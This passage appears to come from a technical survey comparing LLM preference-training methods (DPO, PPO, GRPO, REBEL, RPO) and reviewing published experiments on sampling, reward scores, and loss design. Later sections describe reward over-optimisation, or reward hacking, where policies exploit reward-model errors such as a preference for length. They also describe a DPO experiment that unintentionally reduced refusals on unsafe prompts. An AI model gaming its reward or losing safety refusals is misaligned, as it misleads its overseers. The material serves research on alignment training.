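Using r̄ biases the target somewhat, because r̄ only approximates β log Z(x). Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the group contains both, and π_old gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the loss is lowest at h = 0.91, close to the exact optimum of 1. With β = 0.1, it is lowest at h = 5.7, while the exact optimum is 10. At the smaller β, the target probability for A is exp(5) times its starting probability of 0.5, which is impossible because it exceeds 1.

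*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* interprets online policy mirror descent, the family to which the Kimi losses belong, as REINFORCE with a regularising term. It describes two ways to adapt REINFORCE to old samples: regularising the updates and changing the data distribution, for example by giving some responses more weight.

### The gradient weights compared

The table below gives the gradient weights for a single pair with β = 0.1. The first three columns of numbers use the worked example, where Δr = 1. The last column shows the starting weight for a near-tie with Δr = 0.1.

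| Loss | h = 0 | h = 5 | h = 10 | h = 0, near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.020 |
| DPO, hard label | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| DPO, soft label | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| RLOO, two samples | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| GRPO, two samples | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The absolute size of the weights matters less than how they change, because the learning rate can compensate for a constant factor. The squared and soft-label losses reduce the weight both for near-ties and as the policy approaches its target. RLOO reduces it only for near-ties, the hard-label loss reduces it only as h grows, and GRPO does neither.

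RLOO's weight is constant, but its average update shrinks when h is large because fresh pairs then rarely contain both A and B. If the reference gives A and B half the time each, the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of A over B falls from 0.25 at h = 0 to 0.0066 at h = 5. The gradient never changes sign, so nothing in the loss stops the policy from eventually giving only A.

RLOO and GRPO have no reference term unless the user adds a KL penalty. With the penalty in the reward, RLOO's weight becomes ½(Δr − βh), which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in the first three columns. These are 2.5 times the squared loss's weights, so the two losses again differ only by a constant factor. If the penalty were put in GRPO's reward with two responses, normalisation would keep the weight at 0.5 until h reached 10 and then switch it to −0.5. A separate penalty in the loss avoids this jump.

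## What the head-to-head experiments found

The gradient weights show how each loss treats a single pair, but they aren't enough to predict which method trains the better model, because that also depends on where the responses come from and how good the reward model is. Many published comparisons change several of these factors at once. In the usual comparison, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, PPO trains on newly sampled responses with reward scores, while DPO trains on a fixed set of preferences. If PPO produces the better model, the cause could be the new samples, the information about the size of reward differences, or the form of the loss.

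### Early contests between whole methods

Wu and colleagues compared PPO, P3O and online DPO in 2023, starting all three from the same supervised models and using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. On the questions, GPT-4 rated P3O's answers better than PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons, and better than the supervised model's in 69.3%.

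For these comparisons, Wu and colleagues used each method's highest-reward checkpoint, and P3O's had moved further from the reference than PPO's. Plotting reward against KL divergence corrects for this. On the questions, P3O earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence, with policies of both 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. On the summaries, the two methods reached almost the same highest reward, but P3O did so at a lower divergence.

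On the questions, online DPO ended with slightly more reward than P3O but a considerably higher divergence. On the summaries, its divergence was 25% higher for the same reward. The extra reward on the questions did not lead to better answers. The reward model scored online DPO's answer higher than P3O's in 49.5% of comparisons, but GPT-4 chose online DPO's answer in only 45.4%.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran a similar contest on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of two sizes. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries per run with human-written ones, and the figures are averages over three random seeds:

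| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B | Reward score, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 24.9% | – | 28.2% | – | −0.38 |
| DPO | 42.7% | 29.6 | 53.7% | 64.3 | 2.40 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 | 2.37 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 | 2.37 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 32.6 | 70.2% | 29.0 | 2.44 |

Iterative DPO, PPO and REBEL used the same prompts, starting model and reward model. Ordinary DPO trained on a separate dataset of labelled preferences, so it differs from the other methods in data as well as sampling. Reward alone is a poor measure of performance. The larger DPO model received a slightly higher reward than PPO, but its win rate was 13.7 points lower and its divergence was more than twice as high.

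REBEL's lead over PPO is less secure than its lead over iterative DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, win rates had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across seeds. With three seeds per method, REBEL's 2.8-point lead over PPO is borderline, while its 7.1-point lead over iterative DPO is very unlikely to be chance. REBEL also moved slightly further from the reference model than PPO at both model sizes, and it used two scored responses per prompt where PPO used one.

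At 6.9 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues trained only DPO and REBEL themselves and took the other results from two earlier papers. REBEL won 78.1% of comparisons, RLOO with four samples 77.9%, PPO 77.6%, RLOO with two samples 74.2% and DPO 68.4%, which makes the first three indistinguishable. The PPO figure came from a paper on the implementation details of PPO for this task. REBEL led this specialist-tuned PPO by only half a point, compared with about three points over the PPO that Gao and colleagues ran in their other experiments. Better tuning could explain the smaller lead, as could differences in evaluation between the papers, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with any paper that uses PPO as a baseline.

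In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the same complaint about academic versions of PPO. They suspected these were badly set up, because DPO dominated academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. In their ablations, three settings mattered most: normalising the advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy. With these settings, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to programming.

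The best-known result from these experiments is less relevant than it looks because it compares PPO with AlphaCode, a system from an earlier project, rather than with DPO. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% when it could submit 10 of 1,000 sampled programs, compared with 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. Updating the reference model during training also changes what PPO optimises.

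Xu, Fu and colleagues attribute PPO's advantage to how DPO treats responses outside its data. They prove that, with exact optimisation and a reward model that fits the preferences as well as possible, every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss. But PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss, for the reason Song and colleagues' counterexample illustrates. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside its data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated unseen responses, but the KL penalty on PPO's own samples kept their probability low. On this account, PPO does better because it samples from the policy, not because of its value network or clipping. Testing this requires keeping the loss fixed and changing only the samples.

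### Fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human labellers to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chat Arena. They trained the offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a second preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label new pairs as the policy generated them. Both policies used the IPO loss. The 11-billion-parameter model then compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

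Tang and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gaps were larger on summaries and helpfulness. The setup favoured offline training, since they tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for it and only one configuration for online training. Both policies eventually got worse as they moved further from the starting model.

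It isn't obvious that online training should do better here. In most reinforcement learning, exploration provides new information from the environment. Here, the reward model that scored the online policy's responses was trained on exactly the same labels as the offline policy, so the new pairs added no information about the large model's preferences.

Online training may do better because it covers a much wider range of responses over a whole run. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces that run. When they shuffled the pairs, the offline policy had exactly the same coverage, but it mostly fell back to the level of ordinary offline training and came close to the online result only on Chat Arena. Mild shuffling did not hurt performance. Coverage of the whole run is therefore not enough, and a pair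 seems to be most useful while the policy still writes responses like the two in it.

Better responses also did little to help offline training. Tang and colleagues sampled pairs from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model. A policy trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the supervised starting point and far worse than the policy that generated them. Offline training did improve when the data was close to the starting policy's own output, a setup that resembles the first stage of an online run.

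The results contradict a third explanation, that online policies write better responses because they judge responses more accurately. Any policy can judge which of two responses is better by comparing the implicit rewards it gives them. Online policies wrote the best responses, but their judgments of the original pairs were no better than chance. On the same pairs, offline policies were 60% to 70% accurate and the separate preference models 70% to 90%. Among offline policies, accuracy had little connection with the quality of the text they wrote, so telling two given responses apart is evidently a different skill from writing a good one.

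The gap persisted with larger policies and with a loss that does not contrast two responses. However, the models were small even by 2024 standards, and the main comparisons used only IPO.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found the same pattern with DPO and a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the parameters used to generate responses. Offline DPO never refreshes them, fully online DPO refreshes them after every update (s = 1), and what they call semi-online DPO lies in between. The offline pairs came from the starting model, so they were on-policy at the start of training.

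They trained separate models for mathematics and chat. In mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each pair joined a random correct response to a random incorrect one. In chat, the Athene-RM-8B reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The first results column gives accuracy on competition problems, the second the length-controlled win rate with GPT-4-1106 as judge, and the third the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge:

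| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

With the loss, starting model and source of reward unchanged, switching from offline to online DPO added 5 points in mathematics, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Most of this gain did not require fully up-to-date samples. In mathematics, a generator up to 100 updates old (s = 100) did as well as a current one, which agrees with Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that online DPO tolerates old samples. In chat, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found s = 100 too unstable, although with only 1,000 training prompts, 100 updates meant about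 three passes over the data. Even s = 10 lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7 points.

The source of a fixed dataset also matters. As a baseline, Gao and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses that it had just written and a reward model had ranked. The trained model scored 44.9% on AlpacaEval. In earlier work they cite, DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs, which contain other models' responses, scored about 28%. The labels also differ, so the 17-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of where the responses came from, but it is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that fixed data works best when it is close to the starting policy.

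### The size of the reward difference

Gao and colleagues used the same DPO baseline to test whether the scores are useful beyond showing which response won. DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs, the best and worst of five responses from the starting model. DPO used only the ranking, while REBEL used the difference in scores.

| Benchmark | DPO | REBEL, round 1 |
|---|---|---|
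| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 41.6% | 41.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| MT-Bench | 8.11 | 8.13 |
| GSM8K | 74.6 | 75.8 |

REBEL is ahead on each of these benchmarks, but the difference is small except on the length-controlled figure, and these appear to be single runs. The judge chose the two models' answers almost equally often. REBEL's lead appears when the benchmark corrects for length, which suggests that its answers were shorter but about as appealing. An earlier chat experiment in the same paper had a similar result. With the OpenChat-3.5 model, REBEL lost to the APA method by 12.8% to 14.2% before the length correction and beat it by 17.3% to 14.7% afterward. Matrenok and colleagues' results on length bias agree with this.

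After two more rounds, REBEL still scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, but its Arena-Hard score had dropped to 30.0, below DPO's 34.0.

Sun and colleagues designed their 2025 ablations to reduce this kind of ambiguity. They noticed that MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much during training that they hardly showed any trend. So they treated one strong reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge, used it to score the training data, and then measured how often it preferred each trained model to the supervised one. The fixed training responses came from the supervised model itself, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and a random one. These are the win rates on 1,024 held-out prompts:

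| Loss | Responses | Scores in training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2, fixed | Ranking only | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, KL distance | 2, fixed | True judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared distance | 2, fixed | True judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| RPO, KL distance | 4, fixed | True judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, squared distance | 4, fixed | True judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| RPO, KL distance | 4, fresh | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
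| RPO, squared distance | 4, fresh | True judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO, KL distance | 4, fresh | Learned model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RPO, squared distance | 4, fresh | Learned model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model are averages over three runs, and most have uncertainties of one or two points. Each figure for the larger model comes from one run.

On fixed pairs, using the score differences brought no benefit. RPO with the KL distance, which fits them, did about as well as DPO, which ignores them. On a second set of prompts, from AlpacaEval, RPO was 1.2 points ahead of DPO with the smaller model and 1.3 points behind with the larger one. The experiments favoured using the scores, because the model that produced them also judged the results.

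On the Reddit summaries, by contrast, REBEL beat iterative DPO by 7.1 and 7.9 points at the two model sizes. Both methods generated fresh pairs and used the same reward model. Gao and colleagues built iterative DPO by replacing REBEL's squared loss with the DPO loss on win-or-lose labels. This changed the loss and also discarded the size of the score difference, so either change could explain the gap.

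How the pairs were formed may explain much of the disagreement. For the summaries, both responses were ordinary samples from the policy, so many pairs must have been near-ties, which hard labels handle badly. In the chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses, so few were near-ties and a hard label lost little information. Sun and colleagues included a top-scoring response in each pair, which puts their experiment between these two but closer to the second. If this is right, knowing the size of the difference and selecting pairs with a large difference can partly substitute for each other. Varying both on the same task would settle the question, but none of these experiments did so.

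When the reward only marks a response as correct or incorrect, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, every usable pair has the same difference in reward, so the size of the difference can't be used to choose between pairs.

### The form of the loss

Sun and colleagues' two distances use the same scores and responses, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss. On two fixed responses, the KL distance beat the squared distance by 5.8 points with the smaller model and 6.6 with the larger. This may be because extreme scores have less influence under the KL distance, though Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

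This result doesn't fit well with Gao and colleagues' test, in which a squared loss did slightly better than DPO on fixed pairs. But η was a million in that test, so REBEL's loss hardly acted as a regression.

With fresh samples from the smaller model, the two distances scored within a point of each other. With the larger model, the KL distance scored 7.2 points higher, though the size of that lead is uncertain because each method was run only once at 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues treat the squared distance with fresh samples as equivalent to RLOO, and report that its training became unstable partway through, while every run with the KL distance remained stable. With the KL distance, reward also rose faster and divergence grew more slowly.

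Wu and colleagues compared P3O with a version of online DPO that used soft labels, which take account of the size of the reward difference. This version still needed more divergence than P3O to reach the same reward, though some of its samples were older because they came from a replay buffer.

Online DPO and GRPO are much further apart in design, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that they performed similarly. In mathematics, they scored 58.7 and 58.1, with standard errors of more than a point. In chat, online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval and GRPO by 4 on Arena-Hard. Their GRPO subtracts the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation, and takes one update per batch, so it is close to a plain policy gradient on a group. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of GRPO's normalisation.

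They also tried to give DPO the same information as GRPO by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one and averaging the losses. In mathematics, neither this nor adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss made a substantial difference. Sun and colleagues saw no clear gain from raising the number of fixed responses per prompt from two to four, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw none from giving GRPO more than eight. In these settings, further responses to a prompt seem to add little once there is one useful contrast between responses.

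Gao and colleagues found a similar result when they trained an image generator to raise an automatic score for aesthetic quality. They compared REBEL's squared loss with a clipped policy gradient that had no value network. REBEL improved faster at first, and the two ended with about the same score.

Methods with similar final scores can differ in how hard they are to run. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. This happened less often when they increased a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of its steps when gradients are close to zero. They also had trouble with GRPO when they averaged its loss over each response's length, so they left that step out.

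### How good the reward model is

In Sun and colleagues' table, the advantage of fresh samples reverses when a learned reward model scores the responses. For these runs, they assumed that only the preference labels were available. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to score fresh responses, and measured the result with the true judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy won 57.3% of comparisons and the larger one about 53%, little better than the supervised models and far below DPO on fixed pairs. During training, the learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell.

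Tang and colleagues' online policy also depended on a judge trained on the same labels as the offline policy, yet it beat the offline policy. Several differences between the two studies might matter. Sun and colleagues' fixed pairs came from the starting policy, which is the kind of data that Tang and colleagues found best for offline training, so online training had less to add. Their pairs also always set a top-scoring response against a random one, which may teach a reward model little about distinguishing the good responses that a policy generates later in training. Tang and colleagues' judge took both responses as input together, which they suggest makes such models more accurate. Sun and colleagues leave training better reward models to future work and say only that the simple approach is unlikely to be enough.

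When the judge treated as ground truth also supplies the training scores, the evaluation cannot reveal that judge's errors. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of online RPO on the 70-billion-parameter model, using each round's policy as the reference for the next, and the win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 85.5% to 93.8%. The same model supplied the training rewards and judged the win rate. Gao and colleagues also ran three rounds but used an outside judge, and their Arena-Hard scores fell after the first round. The two studies differ in many other ways, but an improvement over many rounds is more convincing when the judge had no part in the training.

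The choice of reward can also matter far more than the choice of loss. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with online DPO on chat alone, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics alone raised it to 58.7%. Mixing the two in each batch gave 57.3%, and an Arena-Hard score of 57.1, compared with 50.4 for chat alone. Changing the reward changed MATH500 accuracy by almost 24 points, while switching from online DPO to GRPO changed it by less than one. The order of training also mattered, since a model that learned mathematics first and chat second ended at 33.3%, below where it started.

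### What developers have used

Based on their results, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers with a strong reward model or a reliable way to check answers train online in repeated rounds, as NVIDIA did with RLOO for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek did with GRPO for R1. They recommend that developers with plenty of human labellers instead train offline in rounds, collecting new preference pairs each time, as Meta did for Llama 3. In both cases, they would replace the loss with RPO's KL distance.

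Among the other recipes, Nemotron-4 used scored pairs in its RPO rounds, the Kimi models used a squared loss over groups of responses, and Tülu 3 used PPO. Pairs are still more practical when generating a response is slow, because a DPO update holds only two responses per prompt in memory and does not need them to come from the latest policy. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore suggest semi-online DPO for training agents, whose tasks can take a long time, because the policy can keep learning from completed tasks while others are still running.

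## Where training on scored pairs goes wrong

When Sun and colleagues trained policies on a learned reward model, its scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Training can also fail when a pairwise loss makes both responses less likely, when the scores favour long answers, or when the reward model scores the worse response higher.

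### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an error. Training favours responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high only because of the error. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.8 and 0.2. Responses that score 2 above the mean then average only 1.6 above the mean in quality. With errors like these, a fifth of any gain in score is error, but further training still improves quality.

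Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the text the reward model learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

A loss that matches Δr exactly copies these errors into the policy. If the score is r* + e, where r* is the true reward and e the error, the optimal policy is proportional to

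π_ref(y|x) × exp(r*/β) × exp(e/β)

Suppose ordinary responses all score 0, and the reference model produces a piece of gibberish once in a million draws. If the reward model mistakenly scores the gibberish 5, the optimal policy produces it 2% of the time at β = 0.5 and 95% of the time at β = 0.3. PPO with the same penalty has the same optimum, so it has the same problem. Training that stops well short of the optimum may do less harm.

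Measuring this with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, either with PPO or by picking the highest-scoring of n samples (best-of-n), and tracked the gold model's score.

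The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

| Method | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b × d) |
| PPO | d(a − b × log d) |

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. If the curves hold that far, the whole gain is lost once the divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or 7.4 times for PPO.

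Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score took longer to fall. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Proxies did much better with four times as many comparisons, but no better with four passes over the same comparisons than with one.

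A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. A larger β can therefore prevent the gold score from declining, but it did not raise the peak in these experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Choosing β also requires a separate measure of quality, because the proxy score does not show when the gold score has peaked.

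This design doesn't measure the gold model's own errors. If people would disagree with the gold model about the final responses, true quality may peak before the gold score does.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO might be expected to avoid the problem because it doesn't query a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarizing Reddit posts, using policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

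With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's PPO curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as their curve, however, so the results support the rise and fall but not the exact formula.

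IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters, which fits its finite target for h. The 1-billion-parameter policies got worse almost immediately, whereas policy size had hardly affected over-optimisation in the PPO experiments. Policy size probably matters more for DPO because a DPO policy also acts as its own reward model, so a small policy has the same weakness as a small proxy reward model.

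PPO and offline DPO also go wrong for somewhat different reasons. PPO generates responses and trains on their scores, so it reinforces those that the reward model overrates. Offline DPO doesn't generate responses during training, but it can shift probability to responses outside its data without increasing the loss, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

### Retraining the reward model and collecting more data

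One remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit from their PPO curve. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds gives a gold score of

d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

The gain after k rounds is b × d × log k, so each round adds less than the one before. The second round adds 0.69 × b × d, and the fourth adds 0.29 × b × d.

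*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most variants the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all the rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives.

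Restarting each round from the supervised model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A better reward model doesn't necessarily correct this, because a policy that has stopped producing good responses leaves few for training to reinforce.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

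s√(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and say nothing about the rest. The best of N normal draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so even perfect labels on those responses cannot give more.

At p = 1, raising the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on reward from 3.8s to 5.2s, a 37% increase for 500 times the data. The theory suggests letting K grow in line with log(pM), which is about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons.

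To test the limit, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gold score grew very slowly with M. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The growth is clearly slow, but it is harder to confirm that it follows √log M rather than log M, although √log M fit significantly better for the two larger models.

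Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool without training a policy. PPO diverges far more than best-of-n for the same gain, so 13 nats is not a usable limit for PPO or REBEL. The summarisation policies that reached 27 to 33 nats in the REBEL experiments had not necessarily diverged too far.

### Both responses can become less likely

A pairwise loss constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can decrease even when both responses become less likely, as long as the worse response's log-probability falls more.

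Suppose a prompt asks whether the policy agrees with a statement, and the only possible answers are "No", "Never" and "Yes". The policy has one trainable parameter, which measures agreement. On this scale, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Raising the parameter by θ multiplies each answer's probability by exp(θ × position), and the policy then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the training pair, "No" is the preferred response and "Never" is the rejected one. Their positions differ by 1, so h = θ.

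| h | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.86 |

Moving from "Never" towards "No" means moving towards agreement, and "Yes" lies further in that direction. The squared loss has a finite target, but with Δr = 1 and β = 0.1 that target is h = 10, where the policy almost always answers "Yes".

Real models can fail in the same way. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability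 of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. The proposed explanation is geometric. A language model represents the text so far as a hidden vector, and each token in its vocabulary has a vector too. The inner product of the two determines the token's probability. Training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. When those two vectors are similar, their difference points only weakly towards "No" and may point more strongly towards "Yes".

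For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at every token of each response. Their similarity score, CHES, is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on 512-pair groups with different CHES scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

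### How far fresh samples help

Razin, Malladi and colleagues also tested pairs written by the model itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another.

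Sampling from the starting policy is therefore not enough. Training on human-labeled responses from various other models caused no such drop, which suggests that the contrast within a pair mattered more here than where the responses came from.

These models trained on one fixed set of pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy keeps generating new ones. We can work this out for the three-answer example by giving "No" a reward of 1, "Never" 0 and "Yes" −1, and following the policy gradient on fresh pairs without a KL penalty. At first, only 2% of pairs contrast "Yes" with another answer, so its probability rises. As it becomes more common, more pairs penalise it, and training settles with "Yes" at about 4%. Fresh sampling limits the rise here because the reward model scores "Yes" lowest. If the reward model overrated "Yes", fresh samples would raise its probability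 further.

Another remedy, which NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4, is to add a supervised term on the preferred response, −λ log π(y1|x). If DPO trains only on the "No" and "Never" pair with β = 0.1, this term limits the probability of "Yes" to 26% when λ = 0.1 and to 9% when λ = 1. In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the drop returned when more pairs were kept, so filtering requires discarding most of the data.

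The preferred response's probability can fall even when training is working. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If the preferred responses resemble samples from the reference, their average log-probability has to fall as the policy moves away from it. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, win rates improved early in this fall and got worse only later. Developers therefore need to check which responses are gaining probability as well as whether the preferred ones are losing it.

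### Length and style

If a reward model adds c points per token, the reward difference becomes

Δr = difference in quality + c × difference in length

and the policy learns both parts. In the summary data that Fisch and colleagues labelled with a reward model trained on human preferences, the longer response won 61% of the time when the lengths differed by at least 10%. Some longer summaries were presumably better. But if none of this preference reflected quality, it would correspond to a reward difference of 0.45 for length alone. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer response by almost 90.

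A stronger KL penalty doesn't necessarily make a DPO policy rely less on length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length alone predicted the policy's implicit reward better for smaller models and for policies that had stayed closer to the reference. They suggest that a policy relies on simple features first when its capacity is limited or it can't move far from the reference.

In tests, a version of DPO with a length correction in the loss had higher win rates after adjusting for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at low divergence. It also over-optimised, perhaps more than ordinary DPO. The correction removes only one of the errors that the policy can exploit.

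With scored pairs, a developer can apply the correction to the reward model instead, by estimating c and subtracting the length term from Δr. That is probably why the policies Matrenok and colleagues trained on ArmoRM's corrected scores had less length bias. The estimate has to separate length from quality, because subtracting too much would penalise answers that need the space. Style is harder to correct, because there is no simple count to subtract if labellers like a confident tone or neat formatting.

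Length can also contribute to falling likelihood. In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, because extra tokens add terms to the inner product. Razin, Malladi and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length before filtering. Otherwise, the filter would have tended to keep pairs in which the preferred response was longer.

### Pairs in the wrong order

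Suppose response A is better than B, but the reward model scores B higher. Hard labels, soft labels and the squared loss all push the policy towards B, though by different amounts. The table shows how many correctly ranked pairs with Δr = 1 it takes to cancel the first update from one wrongly ranked pair, assuming that the updates act on the same parameters:

| Loss | B scores 0.2 higher | B scores 5 higher |
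|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, soft label | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Squared | 0.2 | 5 |

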